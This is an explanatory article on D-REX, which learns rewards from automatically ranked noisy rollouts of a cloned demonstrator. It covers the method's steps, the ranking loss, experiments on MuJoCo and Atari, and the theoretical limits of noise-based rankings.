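# Learning rewards from automatically ranked noisy rollouts of a demonstrator

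## What problem do ranked noisy rollouts solve?

Learning a reward from automatically ranked noisy rollouts is a machine learning technique for teaching an agent a task from recordings of a demonstrator (a person or another agent), even one who does the task rather badly. A program trains a copy of the demonstrator, makes the copy act more and more at random, and labels each less random run as better than each more random one. It uses those labels to learn a reward, a numerical measure of success, and a new agent then practises to collect as much of that reward as it can. Nobody has to define success or score the recordings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced the technique as D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, aiming to train an agent that outperforms its own demonstrator.

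The technique builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves at a task by trial and error. One standard test is HalfCheetah, a simulated robot that has to run forward as fast as it can. At each moment the robot is in some state *s*, the positions and speeds of its body and joints. It takes an action *a*, a set of forces at the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. A policy, written π, assigns each state an action or a probability for each possible action. The reward R(s) is a number attached to each state, high here when the robot is moving forward quickly. A rollout, or trajectory, is one recorded run of a policy in its environment, perhaps a thousand steps long.

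An agent that chased the reward of the moment would do poorly, since a lunge that ends in a fall earns a lot for one step and little afterwards. Reinforcement learning therefore maximises the return, the sum of rewards over the whole rollout, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The expected return of a policy is

$$J(\pi \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t)\right],$$

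where the expectation averages over the rollouts that the policy produces. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The true return of a rollout is its total under the task's real reward.

In a simulator, the true reward can be a line of code, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula based on the robot's sensors will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Showing the robot what to do is often easier, and two families of methods start from demonstrations.

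### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Behavioural cloning trains a policy, the cloned policy, by supervised learning on the recordings, without using a reward. Each recorded state is an input, the demonstrator's action in that state is the correct output, and training adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the recorded actions.

A well-known weakness of cloning is that small copying errors compound. Each error can take the agent to a state slightly outside the recordings, where its next action is less reliable. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) recall an early self-driving car that drifted towards the edge of the road and could not recover, because its training data came from a driver who stayed in the lane. More data, or better data, can fix this, but even a perfect copy performs no better than the demonstrator. In *Reward learning from human preferences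 and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations from an expert game tester on old video games that are a standard test for researchers. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points, and a perfect copy would do the same. Agents that learned from comparisons between clips, made by a program that read the hidden game score instead of by a human judge, won by 19.

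Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a demonstrator's goal by finding a reward under which their behaviour would be optimal, and then trains a policy on that reward. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) explain in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward is useful because it describes behaviour compactly and carries over to states the demonstrator never visited. In principle, a reward could also let the learner outperform the demonstrator. For example, a robot that can tell a clumsy runner is trying to run fast could learn to run faster than the runner does.

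In practice this rarely happens because of how these methods search for a reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that they typically look for one that makes the demonstrations look near-optimal. If the runner stumbles every few strides, such a reward must score the stumbles highly, or at least not penalize them, so training a policy on it does nothing to discourage stumbling.

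A short calculation makes the ceiling visible. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as forward speed and effort at the joints, with weights θᵢ. The return of a policy is then the weighted sum of its feature counts, the discounted totals of each feature over a rollout. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, one of the main variants, requires the learner's feature counts to match the demonstrator's, and among the ways of behaving that do so it picks the least committal. If the learner's count for each feature lies within δᵢ of the demonstrator's, the two returns can differ by at most

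$$\sum_i \delta_i \, |\theta_i|.$$

Boularias and colleagues state this bound for their algorithm. It guarantees that the learner will not be much worse than the demonstrator, but it also means the learner cannot be much better.

Demonstrations also don't determine the reward. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has a return of zero, so the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, and so is lying still. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, and the all-zero reward meets this criterion while containing no information about the task. Any constant reward does the same if all rollouts last equally long. (If a run ends when the robot falls, a constant positive reward favours staying upright. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their test tasks because the endings revealed part of the goal.) Less trivial rewards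 can also meet the criterion, and the range of different rewards that fit the same data equally well is called the reward ambiguity. Researchers have dealt with it by adding a tie-breaking principle, such as maximum entropy or prior beliefs about plausible rewards, but such a principle adds no evidence about the task.

### What a comparison adds and what it costs

Comparisons add evidence about the reward. If rollout B is better than rollout A, an acceptable reward must give B the larger total. The all-zero reward gives both a total of zero, so a single strictly ranked pair is enough to exclude it. Brown and colleagues note this in the paper that introduced T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), a method that learns a reward from rollouts ranked beforehand. A ranking also covers bad behaviour, which competent demonstrations don't show. The judge doesn't need to be able to perform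 the task, either. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, although no human can demonstrate a backflip in that body.

Their procedure became the model for later work. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network learns a reward that predicts these choices. It is trained with a pairwise ranking loss, which pushes the predicted total reward of the preferred clip above that of the other. The agent trains on the predicted reward while this goes on. It would have been impractical for a person to score everything the agent did, since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With the learned reward, people judged less than 1 percent of that experience.

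That approach still required hours of human labelling. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. At three to five seconds per label, this took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. They estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues used up to 6,800 labels per game, or about nine hours of work at their rate of 750 labels an hour. They noted that a person provides only a few hundred bits of information per hour by labelling. Their annotators mislabelled between 5 and 10 percent of the pairs. Learning was robust to these errors in most games, but not in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and exploration is difficult.

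The main reasons for removing the human judge are practical, since thirty-six dollars is not much to save. Labels work best when they arrive during training. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward learned only from early labels did poorly, so someone has to be available to judge while the agent learns. A method that fixes all its labels in advance avoids this work but risks the same poor results. Judges may also disagree with the game score about the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, which the score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. T-REX needs no supervision during training, since it uses a single ranking of the demonstrations made at the start. But someone has to produce that ranking, and Brown and colleagues, in the D-REX paper, list the cases in which nobody can or will: old recordings that came without a ranking,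 and demonstrations so similar in quality that people struggle to order them.

Ibarz and colleagues had already tried generating some labels without a judge. They paired clips from the cloned policy's early runs with random clips from the demonstrations, and labelled the demonstration as better in each pair. This added 1,000 labelled pairs to the 500 that the annotator supplied at the start. The extra labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where exploration is hard. They made no significant difference in most of the other games, and they did harm in Breakout. The human demonstrator in Breakout averaged 38 points and never used the winning strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks, so the automatic labels favoured mediocre play. Labels of this type have only two grades, with the demonstrator always ranked above the copy.

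### The noise level as judge

If a copy of the demonstrator reliably performs worse as its actions become more random, the noise level can replace a human judge in ranking its rollouts. The noise level ε is the probability that a random action replaces the one the copy would have taken. For example, a copy of a mediocre runner runs about as well as the original at ε = 0, staggers at some intermediate value, and twitches on the spot at ε = 1. A program can record rollouts at many noise levels and label every rollout with a smaller ε as preferred to every rollout with a larger one, which yields as many preference pairs as needed. A reward function that fits these pairs has to reward whatever decreases as the noise rises, and forward speed is the obvious candidate. If the learned reward keeps increasing beyond the speeds in the data, an agent that maximises it will run faster than the demonstrator.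 Brown and colleagues require that the demonstrator be better than a purely random policy and that more noise lead to worse performance.

Researchers used random and perturbed rollouts before 2019, but for other purposes. Boularias and colleagues used random rollouts to fit reward weights without a model of how the environment responds to actions. Fitting the weights in their method means comparing how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations with how often it would occur under the current reward, across all possible rollouts. Calculating the second quantity normally requires such a model. They instead estimated it from rollouts of a uniformly random policy, giving more weight to those with a high learned return. The unknown response probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the estimate. In a navigation task on a 50-by-50 grid, ten demonstrations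 and ten random rollouts were enough to recover a reward similar to the expert's.

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, applied an algorithm to robotic grasping and manipulation that requires only locally optimal demonstrations, ones that no small change would improve. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson, in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, later used it to learn how people steer a probe between soft objects. They explain that the algorithm generates sample trajectories around each demonstration and that its central assumption is that all of them are worse than the demonstration, which amounts to creating preference labels by perturbation. This assumption was not always safe because their users' motions were sometimes slightly suboptimal, so they first searched the random variations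 for any that pressed less on the objects and used those in place of the demonstration.

Brown and colleagues regard both of these methods as special cases of D-REX, with one level of noise and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. A single level only allows comparisons between the demonstration and something worse, while several levels also allow comparisons among the worse rollouts, which show how performance declines by degrees.

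DART, the method of Laskey and colleagues, adds noise to the supervisor's controls during the demonstrations. The supervisor has to correct for the disturbances, so the cloned policy learns from the recordings how to recover from errors. DART tunes the noise to resemble the trained robot's likely mistakes. When four people taught a Toyota robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART improved performance by an average of 62 percent over ordinary behavioural cloning. It involves no ranking, and the resulting policy is still a copy of the supervisor, but one of its results bears on ranking. In a simulated humanoid task, the injected noise lowered the supervisor's cumulative reward by only 5 percent. A competent controller can correct for much of a disturbance it detects, so small differences in noise may leave little difference in quality to rank by.

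## How are noisy rollouts turned into preference labels and then into a reward?

Labelling by noise was the only new step in D-REX. According to the *D-REX Project Page*, a plain-language summary by the research team, each part can be replaced, for example by using a different imitation algorithm or a different way of degrading the copy. The original experiments used behavioural cloning, random actions, T-REX, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

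Brown and colleagues ran this procedure on HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, two robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and on seven Atari games. They used these settings:

| Setting | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1 rollout of 1,000 steps | 10 rollouts |
| Noise levels | 20, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95 | 5 (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) |
| Rollouts per level (K) | 5 | 20 |
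| Snippet length | up to 50 steps | 50 to 200 frames, keeping every fourth |
| Training pairs | 5,000 for each reward network | 40,000 |
| Reward networks | 3, averaged | 1 |
| Reward scaling | running mean and standard deviation | sigmoid function |
| Final training | 1 million steps | 50 million frames |

### Cloning the demonstrator and adding noise

Each demonstrator in these experiments was a PPO agent. Brown and colleagues trained it on the true reward, stopped when it was clearly better than random play but well short of what full training achieves, and recorded its play. They therefore knew the quality of every demonstration, but they did not give the learner this information.

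Written as a formula, behavioural cloning picks these network parameters θ:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{BC}} = \arg\max_{\theta} \prod_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s),$$

where 𝒟 is the set of recorded pairs of states and actions. For the robots, whose actions are continuous forces, training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and recorded forces. The data are scarce (1,000 pairs for a robot), so overfitting is a risk. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues held back 20 percent of the pairs, checked the error on them after every 1,000 updates, and stopped once six checks in a row had brought no improvement. They expect the clone to perform about as well as the demonstrator does on average, or slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are spread more or less evenly at random.

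The program then runs the clone with an ε-greedy policy, which at every step takes either the clone's action or a random one. For a robot with *n* action values, each between −1 and 1, the rule is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s_t \mid \varepsilon) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s_t) & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon,\\ a_t \sim \mathcal{U}([-1,1]^n) & \text{with probability } \varepsilon, \end{cases}$$

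where 𝒰 is the uniform distribution, so a random step randomises all the forces at once. An Atari game has a finite set of possible actions 𝒜, and the probability of each is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a \mid s, \varepsilon) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|} & \text{if } a = \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(s),\\[2mm] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{A}|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The top line includes the extra ε/|𝒜| because a random draw sometimes picks the action the clone would have taken anyway. With four actions and ε = 0.5, the clone's choice is taken 62.5 percent of the time and each of the others 12.5 percent. The program makes a new draw at every step, regardless of the state or earlier draws. A rollout at ε = 0.25 is therefore the clone's usual behaviour with random actions scattered through it, about one every four steps.

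Noise can also be applied to the choice of tactics instead of individual movements. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) adapted D-REX to a game of capture-the-flag between teams of small robotic boats. Human demonstrators pressed keys to choose tactics such as "attack", "guard" and "retreat", and ready-made controllers did the steering. The cloned policy also chooses tactics, and ε is the probability of a random tactic. This noise worsens the strategy but leaves the steering competent. Cloning tactics also produced a much better starting policy, which matters because noise can't make a clone much worse if it already loses nearly every game. Trained on 50 demonstrations, the tactical clone won 99 of 100 simulated games against a scripted opponent, while a clone of the low-level steering commands from the same demonstrations won 2.

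There is no fixed rule for choosing the noise schedule. OpenDILab's *DREX in MetaDrive*, an implementation for simulated driving, uses noise levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 20 rollouts at each. Crowley and colleagues used only 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1, with 100 rollouts at each, because they wanted to leave good play out of the training data and test whether the learned reward would still score it highly. Brown and colleagues started their Atari schedule just above zero because a clone with no randomness often gets stuck.

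### Labelling the rollouts and cutting them up

The labelling rule is a single line. Writing τ for a rollout and ≺ for "is less preferred than", the dataset is

$$\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ranked}} = \{\tau_i \prec \tau_j : \tau_i \sim \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(\cdot \mid \varepsilon_i),\ \tau_j \sim \pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(\cdot \mid \varepsilon_j),\ \varepsilon_i > \varepsilon_j\}.$$

Two rollouts from the same noise level count as equally good and produce no label. Both of the original schedules yield 100 rollouts. In an Atari game, the five levels form 10 pairs, and each pair of levels gives 400 pairs of rollouts, for a total of 4,000 labelled pairs. The same calculation gives 4,750 for the robots' 20 levels, before Brown and colleagues discard pairs with similar noise levels. By comparison, T-REX started from 12 ranked demonstrations in each Atari game, which give 66 pairs.

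Both methods usually train on snippets rather than whole rollouts. The program picks two rollouts with different ranks, cuts a random snippet from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked rollout as better. This turns a modest set of rollouts into tens of thousands of training examples, but makes the labels less reliable. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a rollout at ε = 0.75 may contain a lucky rally and one at ε = 0.25 may contain a miss. If the program picks those two snippets, it labels the miss as better. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues acknowledge this noise but accept it because the larger number of pairs lets them train a flexible neural network from only a few ranked demonstrations.

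Snippets don't suit every task. On the racing game Enduro, agents trained with T-REX on short snippets scored no points. Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000 pairs of nearly complete runs, keeping only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame. Crowley and colleagues explain that short snippets suit tasks that repeat one motion, such as HalfCheetah and Hopper, because each snippet contains the whole skill several times. In capture-the-flag, one snippet may show a boat defending and another a boat attacking, and neither can sensibly be called better. They therefore compared complete games, keeping one time step in 40. To make up for the lost snippets, they formed every possible pair across noise levels, which gave them 256,000 training examples.

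### Fitting a reward to the labels

The reward network, written R̂, takes a state and returns a single number. Adding up its outputs over a snippet, without discounting, gives the snippet's learned return, written Ĵ. T-REX converts the two learned returns into a predicted probability that snippet *j* is the better one:

$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\hat{J}_j}}{e^{\hat{J}_i} + e^{\hat{J}_j}}, \qquad \text{with } \hat{J}_i = \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat{R}_\theta(s).$$

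This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is closely related to the Luce-Shepard rule in the psychology of choice. Each competitor has a strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. Here the strength of a snippet is the exponential of its learned return. The pairwise ranking loss is the average of −log P over the set 𝒫 of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{P}} \log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j).$$

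The probability depends only on the difference between the learned returns. If Δ is the return of *j* minus the return of *i*, the probability simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is one half when the returns are equal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences.

A small example shows the loss at work. Take two snippets of three steps each, A from a run at ε = 0.75 and B from a run at ε = 0.25, so that B is the preferred one. Suppose the untrained network gives A's states rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and B's states 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The learned returns are 1.6 and 1.1, which is the wrong way round. The predicted probability that B is better is

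$$P = \frac{e^{1.1}}{e^{1.6} + e^{1.1}} = \frac{3.00}{4.95 + 3.00} \approx 0.38,$$

and the loss is −log 0.38, or about 0.97. A network that gave every state the same reward would do better, with a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Now suppose that after some training A's states receive 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and B's receive 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The returns are 0.8 and 2.3, the probability rises to 0.82, and the loss falls to 0.20.

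The derivative of the loss with respect to a state's reward is −(1 − P) for each state in B and 1 − P for each state in A. At the start, training therefore pushes every reward in B up and every reward in A down with a strength of 0.62. By the end the strength has dropped to 0.18, so pairs that the network already orders correctly have little further effect.

All three states in B get the same push, even if only one of them made the run better. It takes many pairs to separate the important states from the rest. In Breakout, the border of the screen looks the same at every noise level, so training pushes its contribution up about as often as down. Cleared bricks are more common in the less noisy runs, so their contribution rises. Brown and colleagues describe this as a form of feature selection, in which the network can ignore whatever is equally common at all noise levels.

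Fitting the reward takes little computation by the standards of inverse reinforcement learning. Many older methods train a policy for each candidate reward, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the reward and repeat. T-REX needs no policy while it learns the reward, because the task is ordinary classification with a fixed set of labelled examples.

The reward network can still overfit, because the 40,000 pairs are cut from only 100 rollouts and are far from independent. For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained three networks on separately drawn sets of 5,000 pairs and averaged their outputs; T-REX used five networks. Averaging helps because networks trained on different pairs tend to learn the same well-supported patterns, while their accidental errors tend to differ and partly cancel. The Atari experiments used one network, and training stopped when its error on a held-out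 fifth of the pairs stopped improving.

A low loss doesn't make a reward model's raw scores meaningful. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading them as absolute measures of value and recommends judging the model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether its predicted probabilities match how often it is right), and the behaviour it leads to.

### Training the agent

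The last step is to train an agent with PPO as if the learned reward were the real one. The network's outputs can have almost any scale, which causes trouble for PPO. For the robots, Brown and colleagues subtracted a running mean from the output of each of the three networks, divided the result by a running standard deviation, and then averaged the three values. For the Atari games, they passed the output through a sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

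The sigmoid flattens differences at the top of the scale. Raw rewards of 3 and 6 become 0.95 and almost 1, so a state far better than anything in the data earns the agent hardly more than a good one. The sigmoid also makes every reward positive, so each additional frame of play adds to the return. Since staying alive is useful in most Atari games, an agent might do well for that reason alone. Brown and colleagues checked this by training agents on a constant reward of +1 per frame. These agents scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing, while D-REX learned to play both. In some other games, however, the constant reward was enough for a moderate score.

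T-REX and D-REX keep the reward fixed while the agent trains on it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects to this because the agent may reach states that the demonstrations don't cover. *TROFI* (2025) uses the same loss as T-REX to fit a reward to partial rollouts, then labels every step in an existing dataset with that reward so that a policy can learn offline, without new exploration.

### What people still have to supply

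D-REX doesn't need anyone to compare rollouts, but Brown and colleagues built some knowledge of the tasks into it by hand. The clearest example was a response to agents that didn't play the game. The learned reward often gave a small positive amount just for staying alive, and sometimes the agent stayed on a game's start screen and collected this reward almost indefinitely.

This failure can occur when rewards are learned from comparisons between snippets of equal length, because adding a constant to the reward of every state raises both learned returns by the same amount and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that the constant is harmless when all runs last equally long or never end. When runs can vary in length, however, two rewards that differ only by a constant can have different best policies, and the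 preference data can't be used to tell which reward is right.

For example, a learned reward might be 0.4 per step at the start screen and 0.6 per step during a game that lasts 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the start screen forever gives a discounted return of 40 and playing one game gives about 38, so the agent stays at the start screen. Subtracting 0.4 from every reward changes these returns to 0 and about 13, so the agent plays, even though both rewards fit comparisons between snippets of the same length equally well.

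Brown and colleagues fixed this with "no-op" rollouts, in which the player takes no action. They added four 500-step no-op rollouts to each game and ranked them below even completely random play. The new pairs lower the reward of an idle screen relative to that of play. In the example, lowering the start-screen reward from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the total for sitting idle to 10, well below the total for playing. The comparisons still don't determine the constant, but the constant matters less now that the gap between idling and playing is larger. This fix assumes that doing nothing is worse than playing badly. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this is domain knowledge and that in extremely risky tasks doing nothing may be the best choice. Crowley and colleagues kept the no-op rollouts for capture-the-flag and also ranked them last.

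Methods that don't use rankings can have a similar bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation, tests generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to behave so that a classifier can't distinguish it from the demonstrator. Two implementations did worse than random when the best action was to end the run, but matched the expert in a companion task where prolonging the run brought more reward. A high score in a game that rewards survival is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned anything else about the goal.

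Masking the score prevents a different shortcut. An Atari screen usually displays the current score, and less noisy runs tend to have higher ones. A reward network given the whole screen could order most pairs by reading the score, or by counting its digits, without learning anything about how to play. It would also be using information that the method is supposed to do without. In both the T-REX and D-REX experiments, Brown and colleagues blanked out the score and the number of lives in every game, along with other indicators that varied by game. In Beam Rider they hid the sector number and the count of remaining enemy ships, and in Seaquest the number of rescued divers and the oxygen meter.

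Choosing what to hide requires knowing what each part of the screen means, and the mask may be incomplete. In Enduro, the mask covered the bottom half of the dashboard, which shows the car's position in the race. When Brown and colleagues mapped which parts of the image affected the T-REX reward, they found that the odometer had some effect. It measures distance travelled, which makes progress easy to infer.

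For T-REX's robots, Brown and colleagues also added the simulator's standard hand-written control penalty, which lowers the reward for using large forces at the joints, to the learned reward. They checked that this penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, so the learned part was still necessary. But the robots' final behaviour did not come from the rankings alone.

The remaining piece of human knowledge is a progress constraint used in the Atari games, which requires the snippet from the better run to start no earlier in its run than the snippet from the worse run does in its own. Without it, the program might pair the opening of a good Breakout run, when every brick is still in place, with a late snippet of a poor run, when a dozen bricks are gone, and the label would favour the snippet with no bricks broken. T-REX introduced the constraint, and Brown and colleagues found it worked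 better than pairing snippets at random. They suggest it helps both by removing such misleading pairs and by encouraging a reward that rises as the game progresses.

That second effect is a problem in games where a player's position can get worse. Crowley and colleagues argue that the constraint prevents the learned reward from falling below its value at the start of a run. That claim is a little too strong, because a neural network can generalise in ways that no training pair requires. But the constraint excludes every pair in which the opening of a better run ranks above a later stretch of a worse one, so the data contain no direct evidence that a position can become worse than the starting position. Crowley and colleagues also describe how the labels can be wrong when two noisy runs both end in defeat. The program may rank a snippet from the end of the less noisy run, when the team is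 already far behind, above the opening of the noisier run, when the score is still level.

Their solution requires more information about the task. They train the reward to be higher at the end of a win than in opening states, and lower at the end of a loss. They also drop any pair whose noise label contradicts the final scores. In one simulated game, the resulting reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while the reward from D-REX was too erratic to show either change clearly. The comparison is uneven, though, because their method relied on a score and a criterion for winning that someone had to define, and D-REX used neither.

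## Can a policy trained this way beat the demonstrator?

In the original experiments, D-REX outscored the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. Brown and colleagues also derive a condition under which a learned reward is sure to produce a better policy than the demonstrator's. It is less clear how much of this success comes from the automatic rankings. The theory relies on more varied comparisons than adding noise can produce, and in three of the games an agent given a constant reward for staying alive also beat the best demonstration.

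### A condition that guarantees improvement

Theorem 1 in the D-REX paper assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, R̂(s) = wᵀφ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state *s* and the sizes of the weights *w* add up to at most 1. The features can be simple quantities such as forward speed, or the activations of a neural network's second-to-last layer. Let e(s) be the error of the learned reward in state *s* (the true reward R\* minus the learned one), and let e_max be the largest size of this error in any state. The feature counts of a policy, written Φ, are again the expected discounted totals of its features. The new policy π̂ is certain to have a higher true return than the average demonstration in the set 𝒟 if

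$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*) \;>\; \max_i \left|\Phi_{\pi^*,i} - \Phi_{\hat{\pi},i}\right| + \frac{2\,e_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where π\* is the best possible policy under the true reward. The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible return. The right side is an upper limit on the new policy's shortfall. If the demonstrator's shortfall is larger than this limit, the new policy must be better than the demonstrator.

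The limit has two parts because the new policy can fall short of the best policy for two reasons. It may collect different features, which accounts for a loss of at most the largest gap in any feature count. The learned reward may also be wrong. In the worst case, it overestimates the new policy's reward by e_max at every step and underestimates the best policy's by the same amount. That adds a loss of 2e_max per step, or 2e_max/(1 − γ) over a discounted run.

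With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest error of 0.01, the error term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. If the features lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are positive, learned returns run from 0 to 100, so 2 points is a small margin. The demonstrator's return has to be below the best possible return by more than 2 points plus whatever the feature gap adds. With an error of 0.1 the term is 20, and with an error of 0.5 it is 100, which is the full range of learned returns.

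The feature gap can be large even between two policies with the same return, since they can earn it in different ways. But if the new policy is the best one for the learned reward, we can bound its loss without the gap. Switching between the true and the learned reward changes any policy's return by at most e_max/(1 − γ). The new policy does at least as well as π\* under the learned reward, so under the true reward it can trail π\* by at most 2e_max/(1 − γ), which is the error term alone. PPO doesn't always find the best policy, and any shortfall under the learned reward adds to this bound.

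The theorem is hard to use as a practical test because the largest error covers every state, including those no rollout has visited, and nobody can measure it without the true reward. It shows that an accurate reward and a capable training algorithm are enough to beat a demonstrator who leaves room for improvement. But the theorem doesn't involve rankings or noise, so it doesn't show whether rankings make the reward accurate.

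### How much a ranking can rule out

Brown and colleagues use a small example to show how demonstrations alone can leave a reward badly wrong (Proposition 1). An agent makes one choice among three actions, which lead to a good state, a mediocre one and a disastrous one. An expert always chooses the good state. A reward of 1 for the good state and 0 for the other two explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it gives the mediocre and disastrous states the same value. This error matters only when the agent can no longer reach the good state. A reward learned from a ranking of all three outcomes must give each a different value.

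Brown and colleagues' Proposition 2 puts this in geometric terms. Each candidate reward is a point in space whose coordinates are its weights, w. If rollout B is better than rollout A, the weights must satisfy wᵀ(Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0. This is a half-space constraint, which rules out all the weights on one side of a flat surface through the origin. They measure reward ambiguity as the volume of weights that satisfy all the constraints. An optimal policy supplies one constraint for every other policy, since it must be at least as good as each of them. A complete ranking supplies those constraints and also the ones among the other policies. Extra constraints cannot increase the volume, so the ranking leaves no more ambiguity than the optimal policy does.

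This is correct, but D-REX has no optimal policy, and it ranks only one imperfect clone of the demonstrator and degraded versions of that clone.

The same paper estimates how quickly the volume shrinks. If each random constraint removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, then removing *x* percent of them takes

$$k = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1 - x/100}\right)$$

constraints. For 99 percent this is log₂ 100, or about 6.6, so seven comparisons are enough. Ten would remove 99.9 percent. With thousands of automatically labelled pairs available, ambiguity would seem to be a solved problem.

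The estimate depends on strong assumptions. Every label must be correct, because a wrong one rules out the true reward. The comparisons must also be a random sample of all correct comparisons between all possible rollouts, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible. Finally, the derivation assumes that every wrong reward conflicts with about the same number of comparisons, but a reward close to the true one ranks nearly every pair the same way, so it is hard to rule out.

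The last assumption matters a lot when there are few features. Suppose there are two features, and the candidate rewards and the comparisons point evenly in all directions. A candidate whose weights are at an angle α from the true weights conflicts with a fraction α/180° of the comparisons. Averaged over all candidates, the share that survives *k* comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so seven comparisons leave an eighth of the candidates and 99 leave 1 percent. With many features, most candidates are nearly at right angles to the true weights, and the halving rule is roughly right at first. But with 100 features, the directions within about 77 degrees of the true weights make up only 1 percent of the total, so even after 99 percent of the candidates are removed, some of the rest must be about 77 degrees off or more.

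### Why noise comparisons overlap

Noise produces a narrow set of comparisons. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version of D-REX, in which the program draws once at the start of each episode. With probability ε the whole episode is random, and otherwise the clone plays all of it. The expected feature counts at noise level ε are then a weighted average:

$$\Phi(\varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi_{\mathrm{BC}} + \varepsilon\,\Phi_{\mathrm{random}}.$$

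As ε rises from 0 to 1, these counts move along a straight line from the clone to the random policy. For a higher noise level εᵢ and a lower one εⱼ, the difference is

$$\Phi(\varepsilon_j) - \Phi(\varepsilon_i) = (\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j)\left(\Phi_{\mathrm{BC}} - \Phi_{\mathrm{random}}\right).$$

The coefficient is positive, so it doesn't affect which weights satisfy the constraint. Every pair of noise levels therefore gives the same constraint, that the clone must be better than the random policy. Twenty noise levels form 190 pairs, but in expectation those pairs rule out no more weights than a single comparison would.

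The real procedure makes a new draw at every step, so the counts don't follow a straight line between the clone's and the random policy's. A runner with half its actions replaced by random ones visits states that neither policy reaches very often, such as a long stagger. Suppose the clone's counts are 100 for speed and 90 for staying upright, and the random policy's are 0 and 10. Halfway along the straight line, they would be 50 and 50. With a draw at every step, the runner might lose most of its speed but stay on its feet for a while, with counts of 20 and 60.

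Suppose a wrong reward gives 1 for speed and −0.5 for staying upright. On the straight line, the only constraint comes from the difference (100, 80), which scores 100 − 40 = 60, so the wrong reward is still allowed. On the bent line, the difference between the half-noisy runner and the random policy is (20, 50), which scores 20 − 25 = −5, so adding the half-noisy runner rules out a reward that comparing only the endpoints would allow.

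As noise increases, the average feature counts follow a single path that starts at the clone. This path is straight in a task with a single step and can curve considerably in a long one. Individual rollouts scatter around the path, which makes the pairs look more varied, but the scatter is mostly luck and doesn't affect the noise labels. The rankings give almost no evidence about the value of a feature that is equally rare at every noise level. For example, if a Breakout player never tunnels behind the wall, adding random actions won't show how valuable tunnelling is.

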